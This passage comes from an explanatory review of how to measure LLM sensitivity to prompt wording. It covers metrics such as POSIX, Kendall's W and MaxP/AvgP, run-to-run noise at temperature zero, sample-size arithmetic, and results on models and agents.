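The evaluator averages this over all pairs of items in the class. Suppose two questions both ask about a person, and the model labels the first "person" in all 30 wordings but the second "person" in 20 and "entity" in 10. The distance is then 1/3 and the consistency is 0.67.

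Errica and colleagues suggest reading the two metrics together. If sensitivity is above zero and consistency is high, the rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout the class, so revising the prompt should help. If consistency is low, the model may be at fault. This is a useful first guess, but the formula doesn't fully support it. Consistency compares the mix of labels that two items receive, regardless of which wording produced each label. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to all four items in the running example. Items 2, 3 and 4 then have perfect consistency with one another because each gets two "yes" answers and one "no". But each fails with a different prompt, so rewriting any one prompt would fix at most one of them.

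High consistency also doesn't show that a model performs well. Errica and colleagues point out that consistency would be close to 1 for a model that guesses at random or always picks the same label.

They tried the metrics on five datasets with four models, using 30 wordings of each task description. Once they left out cases with a sensitivity below 0.05, the correlation between sensitivity and consistency was −0.03, so the two metrics measure different things. The results also show that a model's answers can be stable but wrong. When Mixtral 8x7B sorted statements from a dataset called CommitmentBank into three classes, its sensitivity was 0.203 with a short prompt and 0.013 with a longer one that described each class. Its F1 score, which is similar to accuracy here, rose from 0.67 to 0.79. With the longer prompt, rewording had almost no effect on its answers, but about a fifth of them were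 still wrong.

Both metrics work only for classification. They also depend on which wordings the evaluator samples, and users don't choose all wordings equally often.

### POSIX

*POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala et al., 2024) proposes an index that also works for longer answers. It uses the probability that a language model assigns to a given response after different prompts. If the model isn't sensitive to rewording, this probability should hardly change when the prompt is reworded.

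The evaluator first sends all n variants of an item and records the responses. For each response, the evaluator then computes its probability after the prompt that produced it and after every other variant:

```
ψ     = 1/(n(n − 1)) × sum over all i, j of
        (1/L(j)) × |log( P(y_j given x_i) / P(y_j given x_j) )|
POSIX = average of ψ over all items
```

Here x_j is a variant, y_j is the response to it, and L(j) is the length of that response in tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates. The ratio compares the probability of y_j after another variant with its probability after x_j. Taking the absolute value of the logarithm makes a doubling count as much as a halving, and dividing by the length keeps long responses from dominating.

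Chatterjee and colleagues want their index, POSIX, to capture four things: how many different responses there are, how evenly they are distributed, how much they differ in meaning, and how much the model's confidence in the same response varies. In their tests, the index moved in the expected direction as each of these changed.

Because POSIX takes confidence into account, it can be above zero even when the answers never change. If a model answers "B" to two variants, with probability 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other, ψ is about 0.41 (using natural logarithms and counting "B" as a single token). An evaluator might take this as a warning that further rewording could change the answer.

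ψ can also be small when the answer changes. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.51 and B 0.49 after one variant, and the opposite after another. Its answer changes from A to B, but ψ is only 0.04, a tenth of its value in the earlier case, where nothing visible changed. A user would care far more about this change.

POSIX has no upper limit, which makes single values hard to interpret, but converting them back into ratios helps. On a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-2-7B had a POSIX of 0.08 for spelling errors and 1.12 for changes of template. If the logarithms are natural, a change in spelling typically altered the per-token probability of a response by about 9%, and a change of template altered it about threefold.

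Templates may affect POSIX partly by changing the form of the answers. If one template leads the model to write "B" and another leads it to write "(B) Mercury", POSIX rises even though the model chose the same answer. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that responses with the same meaning but different words can have very different probabilities.

The index also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of variants. Chatterjee and colleagues used 21 variants for each calculation, which requires 420 comparisons per item. The evaluator also needs the probabilities of whole responses, which providers of commercial models often don't reveal. Chatterjee and colleagues tested only openly available models.

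### Whether the ranking of models changes

People often read benchmarks to find out which model is better, and for them the size of a score matters less than the order. Rank stability describes how far that order survives a change of prompt. The usual statistic is the Spearman correlation, which compares each model's rank with one prompt to its rank with another:

```
ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (M(M² − 1))
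```

M is the number of models and d is the change in a model's rank. This version of the formula assumes no ties. A ρ of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is reversed. If two neighbours among six models swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 0.94, even if the swap changes which model ranks first.

The running example contains only one model, so it has no ranking. If a second model scored 50% with each of the three prompts, the order would never change, so rank stability would be perfect even though three of the first model's four items are unstable. The statistic also gives a swap between two models 0.1 points apart the same weight as a swap between two models ten points apart.

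Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested rankings across 20 models and 39 tasks. They used more than 6.5 million instances, each of which is one model's answer to one item under one instruction. Ten tasks came from LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple language exercises such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter. The other 29 came from two selections of BIG-bench, a broad collection of tasks. Sixteen of the models were openly available, and the other four were OpenAI models, which were tested in a smaller experiment.

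GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 5,000 instruction templates for 25 of the tasks. A human annotator checked them all and accepted 90% of those for LMENTRY and 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard, which has harder tasks. For the other 14 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues used 7 to 12 templates per task that people had written after the models' training, so the models couldn't have seen them before.

To compare many rankings at once, they treated each template as a judge that ranks the models and computed Kendall's W:

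```
W = 12 × [sum of (R(a) − mean of R)² over all models] / (n²(M³ − M))
```

R(a) is the sum of model a's ranks over all n templates. W is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order, and it approaches 0 as agreement disappears. Suppose two templates rank three models in the order A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. The rank sums are 4, 5 and 9, and W is 0.78.

On the 25 tasks with machine-written templates, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.87. All ten LMENTRY tasks were below 0.55, and Mizrahi and colleagues describe the agreement as strong on only two of the 25. Performance differed between templates by a statistically significant amount on 21 tasks. Results with the human-written templates were similar, with W between 0.32 and 0.91.

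They also compared individual pairs of templates using Kendall's τ. This statistic counts the pairs of models that two templates place in the same order (P) and in opposite orders (Q), and adjusts for ties in either ranking (T and U):

```
τ = (P − Q) / square root of ((P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U))
```

On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates had a negative τ, meaning the two templates ranked more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order. On one task, the model T0pp came first with one template and ninth with another. These are extreme cases, and since a task with 200 templates has 19,900 pairs of templates, it would be surprising if none of them disagreed badly. W is better evidence because it uses all the templates. Each template ran on only 100 items, so models with similar scores could sometimes have changed places by chance.

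Paraphrasing the instructions also changed absolute scores. Mizrahi and colleagues measured how many standard deviations a model's score with the benchmark's original instructions was from its average over all paraphrases. Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average with the original instructions on 7 of the 10 LMENTRY tasks. Small edits could have large and opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

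The OpenAI models behaved similarly. In one prompt that asked which of two words rhymes with a third, replacing a comma with a colon raised text-davinci-002's score from 8% to 85%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the 8% may mean that the marking rule rejected many correct answers because of their form. All 20 models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the statistical methods still apply.

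### Different users need different metrics

Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that no single metric suits everyone. They propose four, all based on the prompts' scores:

```
MaxP = highest A(j)
AvgP = average of A(j)
Sat  = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)
CPS  = Sat × MaxP
```

A product builder usually embeds every user's input in one fixed template, so the relevant metric is the model's accuracy with its best template (MaxP). A model developer can't control how customers will write their prompts, so Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers report the average accuracy across templates (AvgP). For a platform that offers many tasks, such as a general chatbot, they propose the combined performance score (CPS), which is MaxP multiplied by the saturation (Sat). Saturation is high when AvgP is close to MaxP.

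The two versions of the four-item example support their argument. When the failures fall on different prompts, MaxP and AvgP are both 75%. When they all fall on prompt 3, AvgP is still 75% but MaxP is 100%. The product builder would much prefer the second model, while the model developer would see the same average for both. CPS is 0.75 in both cases (1 × 0.75 in the first, 0.75 × 1 in the second), so it doesn't show the difference between the models that made two metrics necessary.

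The choice of metric also affected how models ranked in the experiments. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first by MaxP at 74%, but their averages were only 17% and 15%. A builder who found the right template could have used either model, but someone who typed an ordinary request would usually have got a wrong answer. On most tasks, the three best models under the original instructions differed from those that ranked highest by AvgP or MaxP.

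MaxP becomes less reliable as the number of templates grows, because the best of 200 scores is probably partly luck. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen template on items that weren't used to choose it. AvgP gives every paraphrase the same weight, including ones that few people would write. A developer who knows how customers phrase their requests could weight the average accordingly, and one who is more worried about unfavourable wording could report accuracy with the worst prompt instead.

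Mizrahi and colleagues also found that their metrics ranked models in nearly the same order when they left the faulty paraphrases in, and they suggest that manual checks may be unnecessary. This seems reasonable for rankings, because every model gets the same faulty prompts. But faulty paraphrases can inflate the spread and PSS, so the suggestion doesn't apply to those metrics.

| Purpose | Metric | Main limitation |
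|---|---|---|
| See how far a benchmark score could move with another prompt | Spread, with the number of prompts | Grows as the evaluator adds prompts; item changes can cancel out |
| Describe typical variation between prompts | SD | Plays down one very bad prompt; item changes can cancel out |
| Check whether rewording makes an agent worse | Prompt robustness ratio | Ignores improvements; depends on the original wording |
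| Estimate how often two users with the same request get different results | PSS | Low for any model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong |
| Find items that never change | Share with identical correctness | Falls as the evaluator adds variants |
| Separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of items | Brittleness share | Can be high when very few answers change |
| Decide whether a leaderboard's order can be trusted | Spearman correlation or Kendall's W | Ignores the size of the gaps between models |
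| Find unstable items before labelling any data | Errica and colleagues' sensitivity | Works only with a fixed set of labels |
| Find groups of items that receive a similar mix of labels | Errica and colleagues' consistency | Ignores which wording produced which label |
| Detect changes in confidence, or compare longer answers | POSIX | Needs response probabilities; has no fixed scale |
| Choose a model for a product with a fixed template | MaxP, checked on fresh items | Partly reflects luck |
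| Describe a model whose users write their own prompts | AvgP | Gives rare and common wordings equal weight |
| Choose one model for a platform with many tasks | CPS | Different combinations of best and average give the same score |

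## How many prompts and repeated runs does a sound measurement need?

To measure how much wording matters, evaluators first need to know how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. This is the noise floor, and an effect of rewording is convincing only if it clearly exceeds this floor. The number of prompts and runs needed depends on the noise floor, the number of items and the size of the effect the evaluator hopes to detect.

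In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from business research articles and asked ChatGPT whether they were true or false, ten times each in the same words. They used GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025.

| Result over ten identical prompts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

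In 2025, the model's answers changed between right and wrong for only 13.2% of the hypotheses. Cicek and colleagues call the consistency poor because more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer, but about half of those were answered wrong all ten times, which is a problem of accuracy. Some of the stability came from a bias towards "true", since the model was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had not supported.

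In 2025, accuracy on the ten repetitions ranged from 78% to 81%. If each run had used a different paraphrase of the prompt, an evaluator could have mistakenly attributed this spread of three percentage points to the wording.

In 2024, accuracy differed significantly across the ten repetitions (p = 0.002), though independent runs of one prompt should differ only by chance. Cicek and colleagues don't say in their description of the procedure whether each repetition began a new conversation. If it didn't, the later prompts included the earlier answers, so the inputs weren't identical.

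An average can also stay steady across runs while the results for individual items change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of the same experiment, in which GPT-5 wrote tests for 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid tests stayed the same for only 33 of the requirements.

### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the noise

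Setting the temperature to zero reduces run-to-run variation but doesn't eliminate it, because of batching and rounding on the provider's servers. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that this varying load is the main cause. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the company got 80 different replies from 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero. With software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that such software is slower, by 61.5% in the company's version and about 34% on average in a later one.

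Results can vary between runs even at temperature zero, though most items aren't affected. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, attributes this variation to the few items where two options are nearly tied. Reasoning models are more susceptible because they write out long working before they answer, so an early difference can grow. The combined effect can still be large. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an experiment by Atil and colleagues with five models and eight tasks, in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs that were meant to be deterministic. Some reasoning models, including GPT-5, don't let the user set the temperature.

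*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares repeating a prompt with rewording it. At temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o mini was 0.24 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.57 when it was reworded. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 0.09 and 0.27. Rewording added variation, but an evaluator who tested only the reworded prompts would have attributed all the variation to wording, including the part that occurs when the same prompt is repeated. These shares count any difference in the text, so they don't measure how often an answer became wrong.

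Temperature zero can also make a measurement worse. *GYROval* cites this warning from Miller's 2024 paper on the statistics of evaluations, and a simple example reproduces the figures it gives. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items of a true/false test. At temperature 1, an evaluator can average many runs to find each item's chance, leaving only the variance between items, which is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every item scores 0 or 1 and the variance is 1/4, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

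Changing the temperature can also shift the average score. If a model's chances of answering each item correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, its expected score is 2/3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it gets only the items above 1/2 right, so it scores 3/4. Similarly, a rewording that lowers the chance of a correct answer from 51% to 49% turns a right answer into a wrong one at temperature 0 but hardly changes the expected score at temperature 1. It therefore seems best to test with the settings the real product will use.

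### Separating wording from chance

To separate the effect of wording from chance, an evaluator has to run each prompt variant several times. Repeats of the same variant differ only by chance. Averaging them removes some of that variation, so differences between the variants' averages are due to wording plus whatever chance variation remains.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of an item's wordings and a 50% chance on the other half, so its average is 70%.

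```
variance between wordings = average of (0.9 − 0.7)² and (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04
variance between runs     = average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5       = 0.17
total within the item     = 0.21
```

An evaluator who runs each wording once, as in Brittlebench, sees only the total of 0.21, which is five times the real effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues' upper bound on the effect of wording is probably tighter for Claude Opus 4.5 than for GPT-5, because they ran Claude at temperature zero, which reduces random variation.

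With R runs per wording, the variance between the observed averages is about 0.04 + 0.17/R, where the second term comes from chance variation between runs. With five runs, the total is 0.074, and the evaluator can estimate the 0.034 due to chance from the repeats and subtract it. This requires at least two runs per wording, because one run can't show how much the results vary when the wording stays the same.

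According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more items, prompt variants and repetitions reduces their random effects, but not the effects of choices such as the model, the temperature and the scoring method. For example, a scoring rule that rejects correct answers will still reject them after a thousand more runs. The paper recommends reporting how the result changes under other choices. It also requires prompt variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring, so that the variation attributed to wording doesn't include the effects of other changes.

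Published estimates of the share of variance due to repetition depend on which differences they count. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6% to 1.2% of variance to repetition, but this component seems to capture only shifts in the score of a whole run. If one item changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the score stays the same, and the changes presumably fall into the roughly 25% of variance that the analysis leaves unexplained. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) counts every difference between outputs from the same model and prompt, and puts the share at 10.56% to 33.70%, though it tested only one task, finding new uses for plastic bottles.

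NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a report the agency released in February 2026, describes using a generalised linear mixed model to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST applied it to 22 AI models, which averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about reading tables and a set about judging logical arguments. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions varied more in difficulty.

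### How precise is a test with 26 tasks?

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 26 tasks, runs each one five times, and finds an accuracy of 70%. The standard error measures how far such a result typically lies from its true value. If all 130 attempts are independent, it is

```
square root of (0.7 × 0.3 / 130) = 0.040, or 4.0 points
```

If the evaluator repeats the test with a second wording, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times that of a single score, or 5.7 points. The 95% interval extends about 11 points either way, so a fall in the score from 70% to 62% could easily be chance.

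The attempts aren't independent, though, because an agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same item on a code benchmark. With T tasks, K runs per task, accuracy p and correlation ρ, the standard error becomes

```
square root of [ p(1 − p)/(T × K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) ]
```

| Correlation between runs | Standard error for one wording | Difference between wordings, separate sets of tasks | Difference between wordings, same 26 tasks |
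|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| 0.59 | 7.4 points | 10.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 0.95 | 8.8 points | 12.5 points | 1.3 points |

Correlation between results on the same task increases the uncertainty about how the agent would do on similar tasks, because five attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of five tasks. But it reduces the uncertainty about the difference between two wordings tested on the same tasks, because hard tasks lower both scores and their difficulty cancels out. The last column applies only to those 26 tasks. To predict how rewording would affect other tasks, the evaluator has to account for how much its effect varies from task to task.

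NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Readers can't interpret a confidence interval unless the evaluator says which of the two it describes.

The formula also shows how to allocate a limited number of runs. With 130 tasks run once each, the standard error for one wording is 4.0 points whatever the correlation. With 26 tasks and a correlation of 0.59, it stays above 6.9 points however many times each task is run. Adding tasks is therefore the better way to get a precise score, but repeated runs are necessary to separate the effect of wording from chance. Testing more wordings helps when the aim is an average over many of them. If the wordings' true scores have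 a standard deviation of 3 points, ten randomly chosen wordings determine that average to within about 1 point.

Detecting small effects takes many runs. At 70% accuracy, estimating the difference between two wordings to within two percentage points takes about 4,000 independent attempts per wording. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* also cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that the usual confidence intervals fail on small benchmarks.

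### Noise that looks like an effect

Rabanser and colleagues cap their prompt robustness ratio at 1, so chance can push it below 1 but not above. Its average therefore falls below 1 even when rewording has no effect, and the bias is noticeable in a small test. If the true accuracy is 70% with both wordings and each gets 130 independent attempts, the uncapped ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.08 and the capped ratio averages about 0.97. A published ratio of 0.97 from a test of this size is therefore no evidence of sensitivity.

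The spread has a similar bias, and it worsens as the evaluator adds variants. Under the same assumptions, these are the average spreads when wording makes no difference at all:

| Variants tested | Average spread from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 9.4 points |
| 10 | 12.4 points |
| 100 | 20.2 points |

Testing more wordings also widens the spread because it can find some that really are bad, and Sclar and colleagues describe their spreads from ten formats as lower bounds. A measured spread can therefore be too large because of noise, or too small if the search was limited.

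For both metrics, a simple check is to run the original prompt in as many separate batches as there are variants, then compute the metric as if each batch were a variant. The result is the metric's noise floor.

### Searching for the best and worst formats

A full test of 320 formats on 1,000 items takes 320,000 evaluations. FormatSpread saves most of them by giving up early on formats that are unlikely to be the best or the worst. It uses Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options whose success rates are unknown:

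1. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its possible accuracy. The distribution is wide at first and narrows as results come in.
2. The program draws one random value from each distribution.
3. It tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of items that this format hasn't yet faced.
4. It adds the right and wrong answers to that format's record and returns to step 2, until it has spent half the budget.
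5. It uses the other half to find the worst format in the same way, but now tests the format with the lowest draw. The records from the first half carry over.

Suppose format A has 16 right answers out of 20, format B has 10 out of 20, and format C is untested. If all accuracies were considered equally likely before testing, B's draw beats A's about 2% of the time, and C's draw beats A's about 23% of the time. The program therefore tests B rarely, because it is probably worse than A, and tests C more often, because it might be better.

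Sclar and colleagues used the method to search 320 formats with GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks, at an average cost of under $10 per task. The median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. As with MaxP, luck probably exaggerates these extremes somewhat, so it would be prudent to retest the two chosen formats on new items. The method also gives little information about the formats in between, since it stops testing them early.

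### Estimating the whole range of scores

An evaluator who wants to know about typical prompts needs the formats in between. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, present PromptEval, which tests a small part of the grid of items and prompts and predicts the rest. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners have long compared students who answered different questions. In its simplest form, each prompt j has a quality q(j) and each item i has a difficulty d(i):

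```
probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(q(j) − d(i)))
```

A prompt with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2.

The program first chooses which cells of the grid to test. To spread the tests evenly, it repeatedly picks a prompt with the fewest tests and pairs it with one of the least-tested items not yet tried with that prompt. It then finds the prompt qualities and item difficulties that best fit the results, which takes a few seconds on a laptop. Finally, it estimates each prompt's score by combining the observed answers with predictions for the untested cells. The model can also use descriptions of the prompts and items, which helps when each has only a few results.

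Maia Polo and colleagues report that they can accurately estimate the distribution of scores across 100 templates on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, with only as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full, or 2% of the grid. They suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th for a user who is new to it. Unlike the spread, these percentiles don't keep growing as the evaluator adds prompts.

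The simple model assumes that a good prompt helps on every item. If each prompt fails on a different item, the model can't represent those differences and would score the prompts as equally good. PromptEval is therefore suited to estimating the prompts' scores, but PromptSensiScore and other item-level metrics still require testing several variants of the same items, preferably with several runs.

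### What a report should state

Official guidance on these questions is recent and voluntary. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with a section on analysing and reporting results. A NAAIMES guide published that July advises evaluators to run several trials per item, to use power analysis (a calculation of how many items a test needs to detect a given effect) and to report standard errors or intervals. It also asks them to record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates and the reasoning effort. The provider matters because two companies may serve the same model with different capabilities.

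NAAIMES adds that evaluators should say how they combined repeated trials. If an agent has an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt, its expected score over five attempts is 70% if the results are averaged, 99.8% if one success is enough, 84% if the majority decides, and 17% if all five must succeed.

The following entries show what a full report might contain for an invented test:

| What to state | Example |
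|---|---|
| Variants | Ten paraphrases of each of 200 items, checked by two people, with the full text published |
| Runs | Five per variant, each in a new conversation |
| Model and decoding settings | Exact version, provider, test dates, temperature 1, medium reasoning effort |
| Scoring method | LLM judge, with its rate of agreement with human markers |
| Range | Variants scored from 66% to 74%; ten batches of the original wording scored from 69% to 72% |
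| Uncertainty | Mean accuracy 70%, with a 95% interval of 65% to 75% for similar items |
| Per-item agreement | Two attempts at an item had the same result 83% of the time with one wording and 81% with two |

The variants' scores range over 8 points, against a noise floor of 3, so the choice of wording probably does affect the average. But the per-item agreement shows that for someone asking a single question, most of the instability is chance. Two identical requests get different results in 17% of cases, and rewording raises that only to 19%.

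## How sensitive are recent models and agents, and what reduces it?

Recent models still give different answers when the prompt changes, but the size of the effect depends on the kind of change. Damaged spelling or spacing lowers most models' accuracy by several points, while a well-written paraphrase often lowers it by less than one point.

Romanou and colleagues ran Brittlebench on eight models, using six multiple-choice benchmarks that cover subjects from school science to logic and mathematics. Two models were commercial, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other six were openly available models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning at the minimum setting, so the results don't show how it performs with more reasoning.

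The fifteen changes fall into four groups, and the paper reports the loss from the most damaging change in each. The table shows these losses in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. An added column shows the average loss across all six kinds of word-level noise.

| Model | Accuracy with original prompts | Word-level noise, worst | Word-level noise, average | Padding, worst | Added context, worst | Paraphrase, worst |
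|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 2.7 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 5.3 | None |
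| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 5.8 | 21.6 | 14.8 | None |

The worst case can be far from typical. Claude's largest loss under word-level noise was 6.49 points, from random gaps in the text. The default setting inserts up to ten spaces after about one character in ten, which few people would type. Typos reduced Claude's score by 4.28 points, and extra spaces around punctuation by only 0.19. Its largest loss from a paraphrase was 0.38 points.

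GPT-5 lost the most from word-level noise (9.32 points) and paraphrases (5.66 points). Ten of the fifteen changes each lowered its score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, even though they were as different as a full paraphrase, an added persona and a few spaces around punctuation. These similar drops may share a cause that has little to do with wording, such as a difference between the original run and the later ones. This can't be checked because each prompt was run only once.

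Six benchmarks are also too few for a firm comparison of the two commercial models. Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty. For word-level noise, the 95% interval was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so Claude's advantage could be due to the choice of benchmarks.

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, comes from Llama 3.1 8B with five quotation marks on each side of the prompt. The same marks lowered Claude's score by 1.9 points and GPT-5's by 0.8. The brittleness share, which is the share of variance in results due to wording, was roughly half for most of the open models and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones.

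Only Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B were tested on two further benchmarks, which required written answers. On HumanEval, where models write short programs, word-level noise reduced Qwen's score from 37% to 1% and Llama's from 48% to 2%. The models often copied the damaged spacing into their code, as in "return numbe r", which will not run. These drops are weak evidence of sensitivity, because a space inside a name changes the meaning of a program. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding reduced Qwen's score from 65% to 20% but Llama's only from 54% to 49%. Added context, such as a persona, raised Llama's score by 12 points.

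### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) separate changes in word choice from changes in sentence structure, which a free paraphrase mixes together. One version of each item replaces words with synonyms and keeps the sentence structure. The other keeps the words but rearranges the sentence, for example from active to passive. For the second version, a grammar program identifies which rearrangements a sentence allows, and a language model then carries one out.

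They tested 23 models at temperature zero, from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Qwen3 235B. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.64. Synonyms also affected strong models, lowering accuracy by 9.3 points for GPT-5 mini and 8.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

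These losses are hard to reconcile with Brittlebench's results. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. Synonyms lowered its MMLU score by 9.3 points, but in Brittlebench a paraphrase with new vocabulary lowered its scores by an average of only 0.8 points across six benchmarks, including MMLU.

The most likely explanation is that Kostić and colleagues reworded whole items, including the answer options, while Romanou and colleagues describe paraphrasing the questions. One published example asks which approach expresses an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The model that wrote the synonyms had instructions to keep specialist terms, but it replaced these names of theories, which would make the question harder for a psychology student too. Some of the 7.72 points therefore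 probably reflects harder questions. The figure for rearranged sentences better isolates the effect of wording, since those items keep their terms.

The other two tests showed smaller effects. In SQuAD, the model has to find an answer in a Wikipedia passage. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points with synonyms and 2.7 with rearranged sentences. In AMEGA, the model writes free-text answers about medical cases and can earn up to 50 points for following clinical guidelines. Synonyms lowered the score by about 1.2 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for only 9 of the 23 models.

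### Whether the order of models survives

A large drop in scores needn't affect a ranking if every model drops by a similar amount, as happened on MMLU in the scores published by Kostić and colleagues. The 23 models form 253 pairs, and synonyms reversed the order of only two, not counting ties. On AMEGA, where many models score within a point of each other, 12 pairs switched order. GPT-5 Nano fell from fifth to eighth, and Qwen3 30B rose from eighth to fifth.

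Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change of order, however small, so the MMLU ranking with two reversed pairs would also count as altered.

Without few-shot examples, the average Spearman correlation between the models' original ranking and their ranking on the altered prompts was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added line breaks. A correlation of 0.82 corresponds to about three swaps between neighbouring models. Some of these swaps may be due to chance, because each prompt ran only once.

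Some of the changes would matter to someone choosing a model. With the original prompts, Qwen3 8B averaged 78.5% over the six benchmarks and Qwen3 4B averaged 75.7%. With quotation marks around the prompts, Qwen3 8B fell to 62.0%, below Qwen3 4B's 68.5%. But Claude Opus 4.5 averaged higher than GPT-5 with all fifteen changes.

### Agents

An agent has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers one question, because a misreading at the start can affect every later step. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. No study in this section covers a model released after mid-2026.

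The study tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that require searching the web, handling files and combining several pieces of information. The study used the 165 tasks in its validation set. Tau-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the 26 that the auditors had verified.

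Each agent attempted each task five times with the original instructions. GPT-4o then wrote five paraphrases of every task, and the researchers used the prompt robustness ratio to compare the agents' accuracy on the paraphrases with their accuracy on the originals.

Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but their robustness to reworded prompts varied substantially. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive. One possible reason is that a failed tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can detect the problem, whereas an agent that misreads an instruction gets no such warning.

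The latest models generally showed modest improvements in prompt robustness, but the cap on the ratio could account for part of this. If wording had no effect on either of two agents, one with 40% accuracy and the other with 80%, and each made 130 independent attempts per condition on tau-bench, chance would lower the capped ratio more for the less accurate agent. It would average about 0.94 and the stronger one about 0.98, even though they are equally robust. The real bias is probably smaller because attempts at the same task aren't fully independent. It is also smaller on the GAIA set, which has more than six times as many tasks.

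Agents' robustness scores showed no systematic relationship with GAIA's three difficulty levels, so an evaluator can't assume that rewording a simple task won't affect an agent's performance.

### Does a larger model help?

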